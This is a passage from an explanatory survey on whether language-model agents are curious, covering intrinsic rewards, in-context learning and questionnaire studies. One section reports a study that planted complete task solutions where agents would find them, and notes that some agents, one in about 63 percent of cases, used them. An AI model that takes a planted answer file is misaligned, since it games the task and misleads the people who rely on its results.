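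Simple rewards are therefore reasonable for mazes and most video games, where the same action nearly always has the same result. They are riskier in a street or a crowd, where some things are far more random than others. A designer who cannot tell in advance how random a world is could start with a simple reward and check whether the agent's predictions are improving where it spends its time. If they are not, the agent is probably stuck watching something random, such as a television showing static.

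## Whether language-model agents are curious

The agents in mazes and video games explored because a programmer gave them an intrinsic reward. Most agents built on language models have no such reward while they work. A *language model* is a program that reads a text and calculates a probability for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers it uses to calculate these probabilities, and the weights normally stay fixed afterward. A developer builds an agent by letting the model issue commands, such as one to open a file, and adding the results to the text the model reads next.

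Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that language-model agents, which researchers often describe as curious, explore only by chance. Their co-author Schmidhuber had previously proposed rewarding programs for prediction error and then for learning progress. A developer can make a language model's choices more random, have it write many answers and keep the best, or give it more documents to read. These methods change how the agent samples from the model or what the model reads, but not the model itself.

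### Five commitments

Amayuelas and colleagues would reserve the word "curious" for agents that meet the first four of these commitments:

1. **Predict the environment.** The agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions, and not just what it will write next.
2. **Update from interaction.** Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. **Act to learn.** It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
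4. **Retain the improvement.** What it learned still guides its actions after the observations have dropped out of the text it can read.
5. **Choose what to investigate.** In open-ended work, the agent also sets its own questions.

One example contrasts two agents investigating a new material. A random agent generates many hypotheses, tests them in any order and records the failures. A curious agent keeps several competing hypotheses and works out what each predicts for each possible experiment. It then runs the most informative experiment, revises its hypotheses and uses them to choose the next experiment.

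Suppose the material is brittle, and the agent thinks impurities and rapid cooling are equally likely causes. A hardness test gives no information about the cause if both hypotheses predict the same result, while cooling the material slowly gives 1 bit if they predict opposite results. The random agent is equally likely to run either experiment.

A few systems come close to this standard. WorldLLM keeps a list of plain-language hypotheses, revises them after each observation and seeks out events that the hypotheses predict badly. Amayuelas and colleagues consider it an example of the first four commitments, even though its language model's weights never change. AutoDiscovery comes closest to the fifth commitment. It compares a language model's belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment and uses the difference to decide what to explore, but people still supply the data.

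The commitments describe a good investigator better than curiosity in general. Someone with severe amnesia may badly want to know who is at the door and forget the answer within minutes. They would fail the fourth commitment, but most people would call them curious. Amayuelas and colleagues take their standard from research on artificial agents, where it is useful because developers who call an agent curious would have to say which commitments it meets.

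### Rewards for unlikely answers

Some developers do add a curiosity reward when they train a language model. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained a model on mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers and a bonus for answers the model itself considered unlikely:

total reward = r + w × min(|r| / k, a × average surprisal per token)

The reward for correctness is r, w is the weight of the bonus, a scales the surprisal, and k limits the bonus to a fraction of r. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with w = a = 1 and k = 3. The table uses natural logarithms.

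| Probability of each token in the answer | Bonus | Total if correct | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.11 | −0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 (limited from 0.69) | 1.33 | −0.67 |

The bonus favors unfamiliar correct answers and leaves confident mistakes with the largest penalty. The limit stops the model from earning more for a strange wrong answer than for a correct one.

The bonus raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on four sets of mathematics problems from 48.2 to 50.6 percent. On the 2024 AIME, an American high school competition, the score rose from 20.8 to 23.3 percent, which is less than one extra problem out of 30. When the researchers kept the weight of the bonus constant, the average did not improve. Ordinary training gradually made the model as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones, and the bonus prevented this.

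*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) describes a similar reward for unlikely steps in a model's reasoning. Amayuelas and colleagues object that both methods reward the wrong kind of surprise. A model may split its probability between "begin" and "start," which makes its answer less probable but doesn't reflect a gap in its knowledge. In Pathak's intrinsic curiosity module, the agent compared a prediction with what happened next. These two rewards involve no such comparison, so they encourage varied answers, which can be useful without being a sign of curiosity.

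This criticism applies less well to a second method that Dai and colleagues tested. They trained several estimates of the reward an answer would earn and gave a bonus where the estimates disagreed. These estimates predict something outside the model, namely whether the answer will be correct. With 16 estimates, the average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6 percent.

A defender could also point out that the model learns from experience, since training changes its weights. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that this learning happens at the wrong time. Earlier training may have improved an agent's predictions, but it does not make the agent revise them after an experiment it has just run.

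### Learning within the context window

The strongest reply to Amayuelas and colleagues is that a language model can learn without changing its weights. The text it can read at one time is its *context window*, and its predictions often improve as this text grows, which is called *in-context learning*. Suppose a model has trained on flips of many coins, half of which land heads 90 percent of the time and half 10 percent, as in the earlier example. After seeing a new coin land heads once, it should raise the probability of another head from 0.5 to 0.82, as someone who updated their beliefs correctly would.

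It matters little that the model is a fixed function of the text, because an agent that updates its weights by a fixed rule is also a fixed function of its whole history. Amayuelas and colleagues concede that in-context learning can meet the first two commitments. They argue that it fails the third because nothing makes the agent choose actions in order to learn from them, and the fourth because the learning disappears when the observations leave the context window.

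Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, investigated whether in-context learning could supply the missing motive. They used one model to make predictions and trained a separate agent to gather data that improved them. Their main reward for an observation is the improvement it brings to predictions of everything that follows:

reward = surprisal of later observations without it − surprisal of later observations with it

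The average information gain from the first toss of the coin above is 0.53 bits. The average reward is 0.32 bits if one more toss follows and 0.41 bits if two do, and it approaches 0.53 bits as the number of later tosses grows. The reward is lower than the information gain when few tosses follow because they cannot reveal everything the agent learned about the coin from the first.

The reward can also be too high. Suppose a door has a 0.9 probability of staying as it is each minute and otherwise opens or closes, and the agent already knows this. The agent learns nothing about how the door works by looking at it, so the information gain is zero. But seeing whether the door is open now helps the agent predict whether it will be open a minute later, so the agent earns an average of 0.21 bits for each look. It could keep collecting this reward forever, much like an agent watching a noisy TV.

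Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of in-context predictions can avoid such errors in every environment. For any such reward, they construct two environments with the same average reward but different information gain, so the reward must be wrong in at least one of them. The proof covers environments that involve chance and in which one state affects the next. It does not rule out a reward that approximates information gain closely enough to be useful.

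When each outcome depends only on the agent's action and the unknown facts, as in a series of separate experiments, the reward approaches information gain as the series gets longer. A second reward, a version of Schmidhuber's learning progress, measures how much better the model would predict the same result if the agent repeated the experiment. This second reward approaches information gain from above.

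The researchers tested both rewards on three tasks: mapping an unknown surface, breaking codes in the game Mastermind, and finding out how potions change stones. Without noise, an agent that sought surprise did about as well at Mastermind as the others. When some observations in the three tasks were noisy, the surprise-seeking agent did worse than one that acted at random, while agents with the other two rewards still did well.

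This is good evidence that in-context learning can guide curiosity, so the third commitment does not require changing the predicting model's weights. But the predicting models were small networks trained on each task, not general language models, whose predictions are often less well calibrated. Elmoznino and colleagues also acknowledge that the context window limits how long an agent can keep learning, which is the problem behind the fourth commitment.

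### Whether agents investigate what they find

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that run commands and read the results follow up useful information they did not expect. They put a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it, usually in a file called solution.sh. The models were gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning with extra training.

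| Tasks | Attempts in which the agent came across the solution | Attempts in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday digital tasks) | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

In 97.5 percent of attempts at AppWorld tasks, gpt-oss-120b read that a command "returns the complete solution to this task", but it used the command in only 0.5 percent of attempts.

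An agent might avoid the solution because using it would be cheating or because it could be a trap. Engländer and colleagues had another model examine the agents' written reasoning and found no agent that rejected the solution out of suspicion. Usually the reasoning did not mention the solution. In Golman and Loewenstein's terms, the question of what the file contained was never activated.

On Terminal-Bench, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its use of the solution from 11 to 37 percent of attempts. Removing a specialized editing tool also made agents more likely to investigate, perhaps because they had to look around more. Engländer and colleagues conclude that even with the best settings, agents leave most discovered solutions unused. That conclusion is too strong for Terminal-Bench, where the trained Command A model used about 63 percent of the solutions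 it came across.

Amayuelas and colleagues cite this study as evidence that interacting with an environment is not enough for curiosity. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The test also measures something narrower than curiosity, because a solution is useful for the task and an agent might open the file only to finish sooner.

### Questionnaires and games

In *Why Did Apple Fall*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models the revised version of Kashdan's questionnaire. The table shows some of the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 7.

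| | Joyous exploration | Deprivation sensitivity | Stress tolerance | Thrill seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.58 | 6.20 | 4.40 | 4.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.08 | 4.90 | 3.45 | 1.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.00 | 5.94 | 3.92 | 4.38 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.60 | 5.45 | 3.75 | 4.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.03 | 4.93 | 3.88 | 4.32 |
| Humans | 5.03 | 4.54 | 5.36 | 4.93 |

All nine models scored at least as high as people on the first two scales and lower on the other two. But a model learns from text in which people describe themselves, and it can produce a similar description without being curious. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to act as a curious student, or as a human with no emotions, changed its scores substantially. Some models' answers were inconsistent. On a measure of how well the answers to the joyous exploration questions agree with one another, people scored 0.86 and Gemini only 0.29. DeepSeek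 scored a perfect 1.00, but it gave every statement the highest rating.

Wang and colleagues also adapted three behavioral tests. In one, a model filled in the missing letters of a word and then said whether it wanted to see the answer. An earlier version of the study, *Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground* (2025), reports that models asked for the answer 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 37.8 percent for people. According to the instructions, looking would cost part of a bonus, but a language model has no use for a bonus. The models may also have been less sure of their guesses than people were.

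In another game, players chose between two submarine windows, knowing which fish might appear at each. Models were less likely than people to choose the more uncertain window. Wang and colleagues count this as low thrill seeking, but it could equally be low curiosity, because looking through the more uncertain window provides more information. If all the fish are equally likely, seeing which one appears removes 2.58 bits of uncertainty at a window with six possible fish and 1.58 bits at a window with three. The word game and the submarine game therefore support opposite conclusions about whether models are curious. The comparison with people is also uncertain, because the submarine game comes from research on children.

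The third test counted the questions a model asked a simulated stranger. GPT-4o and Gemini asked more than people did, while DeepSeek and Llama asked slightly fewer.

In 2025 Wang and colleagues concluded from these results that language models could exhibit humanlike curiosity, but in 2026, using largely the same results, they concluded that the models have no intrinsic trait of curiosity. Although the later conclusion is more cautious, the tests cannot establish it either, because a model could have such a trait even if instructions can hide it.

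Imitating curiosity can still be useful. With ordinary step-by-step instructions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on a test of logical reasoning was 42.8 percent. It rose to 45.2 percent when Wang and colleagues told the model to ask itself questions such as "why" and "what if." The model also wrote about twice as much, so the extra reasoning may have helped more than the questions.

Other researchers study the questions that models ask. Javaji and Zhu, in *What Would You Ask When You First Saw a2+b2=c2?*, had models write questions about 1,988 scientific statements as if seeing them for the first time. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, compared models' questions with questions that people from different countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers, and found that the models' were closer to the Western ones. Both studies test how well a model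 can write like a curious person, which it could do without seeking any information.

In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) sorted questions from ordinary conversations into those that explore a subject, such as "What assumptions are you making?", and practical ones, such as "Would you like me to continue?" Across four collections, one of which contained replies written by people, only 17 to 28 percent of the questions were exploratory. Users tended to give longer and more thoughtful replies to exploratory questions. Asking them need not mean that a model is curious, since a teacher can ask a good question without being curious about the answer, and Borah and colleagues make no claim about what goes on inside the model.

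Amayuelas and colleagues propose behavioral tests that depend less on wording. To test the third commitment, an experimenter would offer an agent two actions that are equally useful for its task, one of them more informative. A curious agent should prefer the informative action, and the preference should disappear when the experimenter switches off the agent's curiosity signal. The experimenter can do this with an agent like Elmoznino's, whose curiosity signal is a separate reward. An ordinary language model may have no separate signal to switch off, so the test could show that it prefers information but not why.
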